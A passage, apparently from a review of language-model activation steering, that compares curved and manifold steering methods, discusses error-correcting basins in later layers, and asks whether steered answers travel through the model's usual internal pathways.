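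For many concepts, it is also hard to know which curve to follow. Unlike days, sycophancy and refusal have no obvious order, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave them for future work. *Curveball Steering* (2026) fits curved paths without assuming that a concept is a line or a loop. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) needs neither labelled averages nor a known order. On four arithmetic tasks, its method always reached the intended answer, but its paths were more natural than the alternatives only when there were fewer possible answers.

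Later layers may also correct some departures. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural activations lie in separate regions and that later layers pull nearby activations back into them. If so, a small departure might disappear before it affects the answer, while a larger one could end up in a different region. That would fit the sudden jumps under straight steering, and distance at the layer of the intervention would be a poor guide to what the later layers receive.

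None of these steering results shows that the answers came through the usual pathways. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the steered outputs with natural ones, but in the two-layer example the hidden pathway gave exactly the same score as a natural class-A activation. A researcher could apply Liu and Chen's test by keeping every later unit within its range on ordinary questions whose answer is Wednesday while the steered activation passes through Wednesday. If the model still outputs "Wednesday", the answer doesn't depend on any single unit leaving its usual range, though it could still depend on an unusual combination of values within those ranges.
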